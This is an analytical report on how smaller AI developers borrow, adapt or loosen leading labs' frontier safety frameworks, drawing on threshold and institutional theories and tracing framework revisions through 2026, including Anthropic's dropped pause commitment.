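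Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people in a square, each of whom joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, only one person riots. Granovetter noted that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI developers. If one company drops a leader's rules and the rest keep them, the rest may have been nearly as ready to drop them.

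In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group whose thresholds are *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share that has acted by step *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Sudden jumps also occur when thresholds follow a normal distribution instead of an artificial list. Granovetter tried this with groups of 100 and a mean threshold of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached about 12.2.

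Relationships within a group also matter. Granovetter imagined a person who will join a riot once half the crowd has. In a crowd of 100 where 48 have joined, that person stays out if everyone counts equally. But suppose the person knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. To that person, the share of rioters then seems to be 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. A developer might similarly give extra weight to its closest competitors, so a direct rival abandoning the standards could influence it more than a larger company in another market doing so.

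The threshold model is of little use where people do not react to each other. Granovetter discussed Max Weber's example of pedestrians who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain, and accepted that the model is of little interest if most people would act whatever others did, or would never act. Departures from a leader's rules in the same month may likewise reflect only a shared pressure, such as a new law. Granovetter also admitted that thresholds are hard to measure before anyone has acted.

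The main objection is that real people are less mechanical than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each member of a simulated group a small chance, about 3% on average, of acting out of turn. In large groups, these errors made the outcome much easier to predict. Without them, and with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's critical distribution, only a quarter of the cascades in groups of 100 reached nearly everyone. With them, every cascade eventually reached the whole group, because sooner or later somebody acted early and bridged the gap in thresholds.

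Members' errors helped far less in groups of ten. After 100 rounds, outcomes still varied with a standard error of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 when nobody made errors. Small groups tend to have wider gaps between thresholds and fewer members who might happen to bridge them. METR found only twelve developers' frameworks to compare, so AI developers are much closer in number to a group of ten than to one of 100. A single company's position may determine whether one departure leads to others, and a forecast based on followers' average attitude would be unreliable.

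### Why a wave is hard to foresee

Thresholds are harder to estimate because followers often have reasons to hide their doubts. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this kind of concealment. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public.

In Kuran's model, people choose their public position by weighing reputation against integrity. Each side rewards its supporters, and the reward grows with the size of the side. People also feel psychological discomfort when they hide what they think, and the discomfort grows with the gap between their public and private positions. They ignore the effect of their choice on who governs, because one person's influence is negligible.

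While the opposition looks small, even people who dislike the government a lot support it in public. If a minor event makes the opposition look larger, the people with the strongest objections switch sides first. This makes the opposition look larger still, which draws in people with milder objections. A government can lose its support quickly this way even if nobody's private opinion has changed.

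Kuran's best evidence is how badly well-informed people misjudged Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, was publicly predicting victory in the spring of 1978 but told close associates that the Shah would survive. The collapse of the East European governments in 1989 surprised people in much the same way. Kuran had presented the model at a conference in March 1988, so he did not design it to fit that collapse.

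For an AI developer, the equivalent of a satellite party's public support is a published commitment or praise for a leading lab's approach. If customers and regulators expect such statements, a developer will make them whether it privately thinks the rules are excellent, too strict or too weak. The statements are therefore poor evidence of how long it will keep to the rules.

Kuran assumes that a single citizen can ignore the effect of their choice on the outcome, but a large follower can't, because its departure might by itself discredit the leader's rules. Such a follower may stay for fear of starting a collapse, or may use the threat of leaving to bargain for changes.

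A more general objection is that nobody can observe private preferences beforehand, and after a revolution many people have reason to say they had always opposed the old government. Kuran's theory explains why revolutions come as a surprise but cannot predict which government will fall next. It also has to explain why such collapses are uncommon, which *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) studied by testing the theory in computer simulations.

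Kurzman (2004) argues in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation* that causal explanations assume people have particular states of mind. People in the middle of a revolution may instead be confused, and then no explanation of this kind would fit them. Similarly, a company's executives, researchers and lawyers may disagree about a leader's rules, and the company may have no settled preference to hide until something forces a decision.

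### What sets off the first departure

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given, and Kuran thought an event unimportant in itself could start a revolution. Reuter and Gandhi (2010) are more definite in *Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties*. They studied non-democratic governments that rule with the help of a dominant party but hold multi-party elections, so the party's politicians can leave and run against it.

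Reuter and Gandhi found that such defections become more likely as incomes fall, and that the ruling coalition is most vulnerable when an election coincides with a weak economy. Economic decline helps ambitious politicians gather support, and an election gives them a chance to use it. In the staying condition, *o* is highest when both are present. Cárdenas's departure from Mexico's ruling party before the 1988 election, after years of economic crisis, fits the pattern.

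This suggests that an AI developer will drop a leading lab's safety rules only when the lab is visibly weaker and the developer has an occasion to choose again. The lab might be weaker because it has had a serious security failure or because rivals have caught up with its models. The occasion might be a contract renewal, a new model release or the date a law takes effect. Without one, a dissatisfied follower may keep the old rules for years because nobody in the company has to decide anything.

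The comparison is loose, however. Reuter and Gandhi studied politicians inside the dominant party, who could hope to replace its leaders, whereas a small developer that drops a leading lab's rules doesn't become a leading lab by doing so. Voters can also punish a government for a bad economy, but no electorate decides which company's safety rules others should follow. The finding is better evidence that timing matters than that any particular sign of weakness does.

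### Rules on paper and rules in practice

A follower that finds the rules too burdensome can adopt them formally without following them in practice, instead of leaving. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why organisations often do this and why it need not involve much dishonesty.

They first argue that society comes to regard certain departments, programmes and procedures as signs of a responsible organisation. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve its work, and it can take them ready-made. These advantages are close to what *a* and *s* measure in the staying condition.

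These general rules can be hard to apply to an organisation's particular work. They cost money, they may not suit the case at hand, and some conflict with each other. The organisation could reject the rules, admit that they don't work or promise to reform later, but each would damage the legitimacy it wanted. It is easier to do what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting the daily work depart from it. Managers set vague goals, avoid collecting data on results and make inspection a ceremony. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals count the patients they treat and try to ignore how many they cure. As a result, organisations in the same industry have similar formal structures but may work very differently.

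An AI developer could do the same with a borrowed framework. It might appoint a safety committee, publish a table of capability thresholds and report every year that it ran tests, without recording whether any result changed a release.

With the earlier numbers, a follower can do better by complying only on paper than by obeying or leaving. Suppose that writing and publishing the framework makes up 1 of the 4 units of burden from obedience, and that the chance of the neglect being discovered and punished is 0.2. Compliance on paper is then worth 2 + 3 − 1 − (0.2 × 4) = 3.2, while real obedience is worth 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 and leaving is worth 1 − 2 = −1. Even if the outside option improves to 4, leaving is worth only 2, so a follower that would otherwise have left stays and complies on paper. Real obedience becomes the better choice only if the chance of discovery and punishment rises above 0.75.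 A leading lab could therefore keep all its followers while hardly any of them carried out the tests.

Meyer and Rowan think compliance on paper usually rests on good faith, although the calculation makes it look like deliberate fraud. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and outsiders assume the same about the organisation. In a developer where one team writes the framework and another trains the models, both teams could honestly believe that someone else was checking the results.

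Decoupling is easiest where outsiders cannot judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast schools, whose results are hard to assess, with carmakers, whose customers and governments can inspect every car. AI safety falls between the two. An outsider with access to a model can repeat many of the tests, but establishing that a safeguard is strong enough to prevent a rare disaster is much harder.

The main objection to the theory is that it may underrate the effect of formal rules. A developer that publishes a framework for appearances may have to hire people to administer it, and those people will want real test results to report. Meyer and Rowan also argued largely from examples. According to Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, many later researchers treated similarity among organisations as a cause of copying, though the theory had presented it as a possible result.

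### Four predictions about AI developers

Whether a follower breaks away probably depends more on its alternatives and the penalties for leaving than on what it thinks of the rules. A company that builds on a leading lab's model is likely to leave soon after a rival offers a comparable model on easier terms, particularly if its contract is up for renewal. A follower that complains about the rules but has nowhere better to go will probably stay. This prediction would be wrong if most departures came after disputes about safety, when the follower's alternatives had not changed.

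When a leading lab loosens an expensive rule, the followers that obey it will probably loosen theirs too, and few will leave in protest. Followers that comply only on paper have less reason to revise their text, because the old rule cost them little. Such loosening would be unwelcome, but it would be a sign that the rule had been affecting what companies did. If many followers kept obeying the stricter rule despite the expense, that would be evidence against this prediction.

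Compliance only on paper should be most common where outsiders cannot check test results, and followers' written frameworks should resemble the leader's more closely than their testing does. The prediction would be wrong if developers with borrowed frameworks published test results with dates and delayed risky releases about as often as leading labs with similarly capable models.

A follower that leaves a leader but still needs a framework, because a law or its customers require one, will probably adopt the rules of another leading lab or an industry body, much as the East German satellite parties found new patrons. Borrowing rules still saves it as much work as before. Developers with large research staffs are the most likely exceptions. If small developers that are legally required to publish a framework regularly left a leader and then worked out their own thresholds, the comparison with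 the East German parties would be misleading on this point.

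## Do smaller AI developers take their safety rules from a leading lab?

Smaller developers have mostly borrowed the format of a safety framework but filled it with different content. Five examples published after the leading labs: Naver (a South Korean internet company), Magic (an American start-up that builds coding models), G42 (a technology group in Abu Dhabi), Cohere (a Canadian company that sells models to businesses) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company). Of the five, only Naver used numbers that probably came from a leading lab.

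### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, trying out an idea that METR, an outside organization, had introduced that year. Anthropic hoped other developers would adopt it too, and still says that rules of this kind should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". It had a practical reason to want this because, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, one developer's precautions do less good if its competitors don't take comparable ones.

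OpenAI followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so on 17 May 2024. Later that May, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks for severe risks. According to METR, only these three labs already had detailed frameworks. Four more companies signed later.

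Naver published its framework in June 2024 and Magic in July. No other developer published one for seven months. Then seven did within fifteen days in February 2025: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA. These dates come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), for which Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks. Zhu still counted twelve developers in September 2026, so the number had not grown in a year and a half.

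That leaves eight of the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The pledge was voluntary and carried no penalties.

### What the five borrowed

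METR checked each framework for nine elements. The three leading labs' frameworks have all nine, while the five later ones vary a great deal.

| Element | Magic | Naver | G42 | Cohere | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protection of model weights against theft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards on released models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
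| Conditions for halting a release | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Timing or frequency of tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules for updating the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five kept the least demanding elements, such as a promise to update the document. They dropped more of the rules on testing and halting, which can delay a product.

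Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) is the best evidence of copying. Naver aimed to test its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, and suggested estimating performance from the computing power used in training. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's first framework had set the same intervals, with tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. The technology doesn't require these numbers, and Anthropic, for example, used a fourfold increase and six months in the May 2025 version of its framework.

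Naver did not copy DeepMind's capability thresholds. It sorted systems by purpose and by how much they needed safety guardrails:

- A general-purpose system that needs few guardrails can go out, with monitoring afterwards.
- A general-purpose system that needs many has to wait for further safety measures.
- A special-purpose system that needs few is open only to authorised users.
- A special-purpose system that needs many stays unreleased.

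Naver's example of a special use was making biochemical weapons. The scheme set no capability threshold for adding guardrails, so Naver's staff had to decide case by case. Naver also emphasised tests built for Korean language and culture, for which an American lab's rules would have been little help. In July 2026 it replaced the whole document with *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, which is organised around Naver's services and Korea's new AI law and no longer has the sixfold trigger.

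Magic's policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and spread, and possibly biological weapons. The leading labs' frameworks cover the same dangers, according to METR's 2024 comparison. But Magic called its capability levels "illustrative" and put off designing detailed tests until it was ready to deploy advanced coding models. The trigger was a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability.

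This arrangement saves a small company money, because it can skip expensive weapons tests while its models are weak at coding. It would fail if a model became dangerous in biology before it became good at programming. METR has written a template with the same design for developers behind the frontier. It calls for only low-cost tests below a "General Capability Threshold" and thorough tests above it. Magic's policy is closer to this template than to any leading lab's framework, though the resemblance doesn't show which came first.

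G42 is the only one of the five with all nine elements. Its thresholds cover biological weapons and cyberattacks but not automated AI research, which all three leading labs include. G42 acknowledges help from METR and from SaferAI, which advises on AI risk management. SaferAI's founder said in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI "co-wrote" the framework (Campos, 2025). G42 therefore delegated some of the work, but to advisers who have no model to withdraw and no commercial hold over it.

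The biological thresholds are similar in several frameworks. Magic's applies if a model helps a non-expert make a pandemic agent or helps an expert make a new one. G42's refers to a person with "only introductory biology experience" or to the design of much more damaging weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic also distinguish between helping beginners make known weapons and helping experts make new ones. But the passages METR quotes from those two labs date from 2025, and Magic wrote its threshold in July 2024. Earlier versions may have influenced Magic, though the similarity could also come from the problem they all address. A model can make biological attacks worse by helping more people make known weapons or by helping experts make new ones, and anyone who thought about the danger for long would probably identify both risks.

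Cohere took the least from the leaders. It published a framework, as it had promised, but the framework covers different risks from theirs: malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, all of which a business customer might encounter. It sets no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting anything.

xAI kept thresholds but expressed them as scores on published tests, which most other developers avoid. Its version of December 2025 accepted a model for release if it had a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. An outsider could check this rule more easily than OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. It was also very lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

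### Large companies that came late

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks almost a year and a half after Anthropic's, although all three are much larger than Anthropic or OpenAI and can afford to work out their own rules. Two of them still used terms similar to those in other developers' frameworks. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" are close in name and function to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", and Microsoft grades dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four grades as in OpenAI's original framework.

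Meta chose a different standard, with thresholds that depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of several threat scenarios. A model that adds nothing to what people can already get elsewhere would not cross the threshold, however capable it was. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk.

Microsoft may have used OpenAI's grades only because regulators and customers already understood them, and it could easily drop them. Smaller developers have less choice, since a company without biosecurity specialists would struggle to replace a borrowed threshold with a better one.

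### How much substance did they take?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to test how much it commits its developer to do. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them.

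Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that had copied all of Anthropic's text would also have scored about 34%, so most of the others had not done this. A framework that combined the strongest commitment any company made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so no developer had done that either.

| Area | Best available from any developer | Median |
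|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap in governance is surprising if followers borrow rules to save effort. Copying a rule that creates a senior risk officer or an internal audit takes no scientific research, and other industries have used such rules for decades. Yet the median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. These commitments are easy to write, but they give someone inside the company the power to object to a release. In the staying condition, *s* is small and *c* is large, so few developers borrow them.

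SaferAI's staff carried out this study, and SaferAI had developed the risk management approach behind the criteria and helped write one of the twelve frameworks. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so others can check them. They scored only whether a commitment appeared in the text, so a high score doesn't prove that a company keeps its commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which doesn't score the frameworks, similarly found that they share a general approach but differ in their thresholds, how often they require tests, and whether the last resort is to delete a model or only to pause work on it.

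### Where the resemblance came from

Copying from a leading lab is the best explanation for Naver's test intervals and a plausible one for some of Amazon's and Microsoft's terms. It explains little about Cohere's or xAI's safety rules.

METR's influence is wider but harder to isolate. It publishes example drafts and offers to help developers write a framework, as it did for G42. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) takes most of its content from the European Union's Code of Practice and some from METR's comparison of published company frameworks. A developer that used this draft would be borrowing indirectly from the leading labs, perhaps without knowing which lab a rule came from. METR describes the drafts as illustrations, does not recommend them as they stand, and cannot make anyone follow them.

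The Seoul pledge best explains when companies published their frameworks. Seven came out in February 2025, around the time of the next summit in the series, in Paris, when signatories could expect questions about their promise. The pledge doesn't explain the frameworks' content, because Cohere's and NVIDIA's are so unlike the leaders'.

All twelve published their first frameworks before either of the main laws applied, so law cannot explain why they began publishing them, though it does explain a good deal about the later versions.

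### What California and the European Union require

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), this duty applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up like Magic is therefore unlikely to be covered, and if it isn't, the law adds nothing to *qL*, the company's expected penalty for dropping its safety rules.

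A covered developer must describe in its framework how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to serious incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), it must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

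The law lets developers choose their own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since vague commitments are harder to break.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Act reaches smaller models than the American laws do. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025, which is voluntary, but those that don't sign must prove their compliance in some other way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations for these models began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement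 starting a year later.

The Code is more specific than California's law. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The framework's thresholds must be measurable and include at least one level that the model has not yet reached, according to the text METR reproduces. Developers therefore have to plan for risks their models do not yet pose.

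The European Commission's first list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty. Leading labs and smaller developers thus accepted the same text. Neither group had written it alone, since independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the safety chapter.

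The frameworks' dates and wording show the effect of regulation. xAI replaced its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the California law took effect. Its next version, in June 2026, dropped the numerical honesty threshold and promised to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a term from the European Code. Even Anthropic took wording from the law. Zhu found that the promise to justify changes within 30 days in its separate compliance framework, published in December 2025, matches California's statute almost word for word. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

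The leading labs had influenced the law in turn. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules, reproduces a passage of SB 53 stating that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported enough. CSIS compared six American state bills and found that those close to existing industry practice became law, while more demanding ones failed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed the most demanding, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

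A company bound by SB 53 therefore has to follow a practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind started, even if it has never read their frameworks. But the law does not give those labs control over the company, because a state can change the law without asking them and enforces it against them as well. Illinois has already gone further than California by making outside evaluation compulsory, and New York has passed a law similar to California's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, treats it as still an open question which companies such laws should cover. How many smaller developers have a legal reason to keep a framework will depend on which companies are covered.

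### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have taken their rules mainly from the state and from industry bodies. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that such rules mostly cover content and ordinary security. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is only guidance. The framework's third version is dated 14 September 2026, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026).

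In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test models before release and throughout their use. An update in July 2025 extended the commitments to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. The commitments are general. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require developers to maintain frameworks with capability thresholds.

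The closest Chinese equivalent of a leading lab's framework came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. Their July 2025 framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Its recommended biology tests include LAB-Bench, which Anthropic has also used. The two organisations wrote the framework as a model for other developers to adopt, so their role is more like METR's than a leading lab's.

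DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but has not published the results. It may be more careful than its public documents suggest, though nobody outside the company can confirm that.

### First signatories and later ones

Frameworks differ so much in wording that it is hard to compare how well companies comply. The White House's 2023 voluntary commitments offer a better test because sixteen companies signed nearly the same text at different times. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

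Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company scored a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

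Earlier signatories tended to do better. Six of the first seven companies to sign had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The seventh, Inflection, and the nine later signatories can't have averaged more than about 47% as a group, given the overall average.

The difference is sharpest for the protection of model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. All nine later signatories scored zero on this commitment. Of the seven first signatories, Inflection and Meta also scored zero, while the other five averaged about 54%.

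This fits the idea that companies which join later are more likely to comply only on paper, but there are other explanations. The first signatories probably already did much of what they promised, and may have helped shape the text to match. They also had more time to comply, especially compared with Apple, which signed only five months before the study's cut-off date. Some later signatories barely develop models of their own, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them. And a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, but this method would count that secrecy as failure.

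The White House changed one term to suit the later group. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any in the industry at the time, so a company well behind the leaders could have signed it without ever having to do anything. The September text applied to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. This gave the later signatories a duty that could affect them, but they published less evidence of carrying it out.

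## What did other developers do when a leading lab changed its commitments?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Four other developers revised their safety frameworks over the next five months, and one of them, Meta, loosened a somewhat similar rule. But the timing and content of these revisions offer little evidence that anyone was copying Anthropic. When Anthropic took stricter steps that autumn, OpenAI promised within days to match one of them, but what it did two months later fell short.

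### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came out in September 2023 and set out a series of "AI Safety Levels", with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to stop developing and releasing its models temporarily if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

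Anthropic softened this promise before dropping it. In October 2024 it replaced the general pledge to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until the safeguards were ready. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of that revision. But much of the promise survived. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed the third level's security, and would not resume until that security was in place. In some cases it would delete a model's weights.

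### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to implement regardless of what other companies do, alongside a second list of those it thinks the whole industry would have to implement to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

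The two lists differ most for the most capable models. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections and expected to meet the industry standard too. For models that could do the work of large teams of top researchers, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states could not use these models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan at that level is to do ambitious security research, keep full logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings. It could do all of this without meeting the standard it recommends to other developers.

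Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in certain cases, let outside experts review an almost complete version. It sets public safety goals and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as binding.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
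- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Anthropic's reasons rested on the argument that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. But every leading lab can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

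Anthropic could instead have kept the old promise and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. This would have been much like complying only on paper, and outsiders would have found it harder to notice than an open change.

### How Zhu counted the changes

Finding out whether others followed requires comparing successive frameworks commitment by commitment, as Zhu did in September 2026. Zhu's corpus contains 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and nine related documents. Seven of the developers had revised their frameworks, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven.

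A commitment was any statement that bound the developer to a practice, however weakly. Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added it, or moved it to another document. A change counted as material only if it altered at least one of six things:

- the commitment's scope
- its threshold or trigger
- who had to act
- how binding it was
- what the developer would disclose
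- what a test result obliged the developer to do

Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Excluding additions, developers made material changes to 306 commitments, of which they weakened, removed or moved 230 (75%).

Zhu then checked whether readers could have learned of each change from the developer's own account of the revision. For 64% of material changes, the account did not identify both the change and its direction. This was true of 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. For 30% of material changes, the account did not mention even the general type of commitment, and this rate was almost the same for weakenings and strengthenings.

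A developer can follow a leading lab in loosening a commitment only if it notices the change. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its commitment to pause unilaterally, but it did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A developer that reads only announcements would miss the second change.

No person other than Zhu checked the coding, which is a serious limitation. Claude, Anthropic's model, coded the rows first. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. Claude models then repeated the coding three times and recoded the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with Zhu. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

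On the sample, those two models' codes closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and which way it went, with agreement of at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was only about 0.6 on how fully the developer had announced a change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The counts of weakened commitments are therefore more reliable than the figures on announcements. But all the models came from one family and applied rules that Zhu had written, so these checks could easily miss a flaw in the rules. Anthropic makes the models, but this doesn't seem to have biased the coding in its favor, since they helped to code its version 3.0 as one of the most heavily weakened revisions.

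### Other developers' revisions in 2026

Five other developers revised their frameworks in the first seven months of 2026. In the table, "weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved elsewhere, and the percentage leaves out additions.

| Revision | Date | Weakened | Strengthened | Share weakened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February | 9 | 4 | 69% | 8 |
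| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February | 56 | 4 | 93% | 26 |
| Meta 2 | 7 April | 11 | 13 | 46% | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April | 6 | 10 | 38% | 11 |
| xAI | 30 June | 24 | 10 | 71% | 10 |
| Naver 2.0 | 7 July | 11 | 4 | 73% | 9 |

Microsoft's revision came about three weeks before Anthropic's, so it cannot have been a response to it. Of the four later developers, xAI and Naver mostly weakened the commitments they changed, while Meta and DeepMind strengthened more commitments than they weakened.

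Even xAI's and Naver's high shares do not show that they followed Anthropic, because developers had been weakening their commitments for years. By Zhu's count, companies other than Anthropic weakened 75 of the 100 existing commitments that they materially changed before version 3.0. Afterwards they weakened 52 of 89, or 58%. If Anthropic's example had led others to weaken their commitments, the share should have risen. The comparison is rough because the two periods involve different companies and because OpenAI, which weakened 30 of 32 commitments in April 2025, raises the earlier share considerably. Without OpenAI, the earlier share is 66%, still higher than the later one.

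The shares also weight all commitments equally, so dropping a promise to pause counts the same as making a review less frequent. They leave out new commitments, of which Meta added 57. Evidence that other developers had loosened the same commitments as Anthropic would be better.

Meta came closest to following Anthropic. Under its old framework, it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Since April 2026, it may release one if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Meta describes this in its list of changes as a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change came six weeks after Anthropic's version 3.0, which might have encouraged it. But Meta still requires working safeguards before release, much as OpenAI does at its "High" level. It moved towards the leading labs' usual design, whereas Anthropic had given up a guarantee that safeguards would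 always come first. Six weeks is also a short time to rewrite a framework of more than 40 pages, although Meta could have changed one rule late in the process.

Some developers also resembled Anthropic in dropping or replacing numerical criteria. In version 3.0 Anthropic stopped requiring a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective computing power. Naver dropped its sixfold trigger in July, a week after xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty. DeepMind, however, had already removed a number in September 2025, when it deleted the example from a threshold it had defined as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from recent rates.

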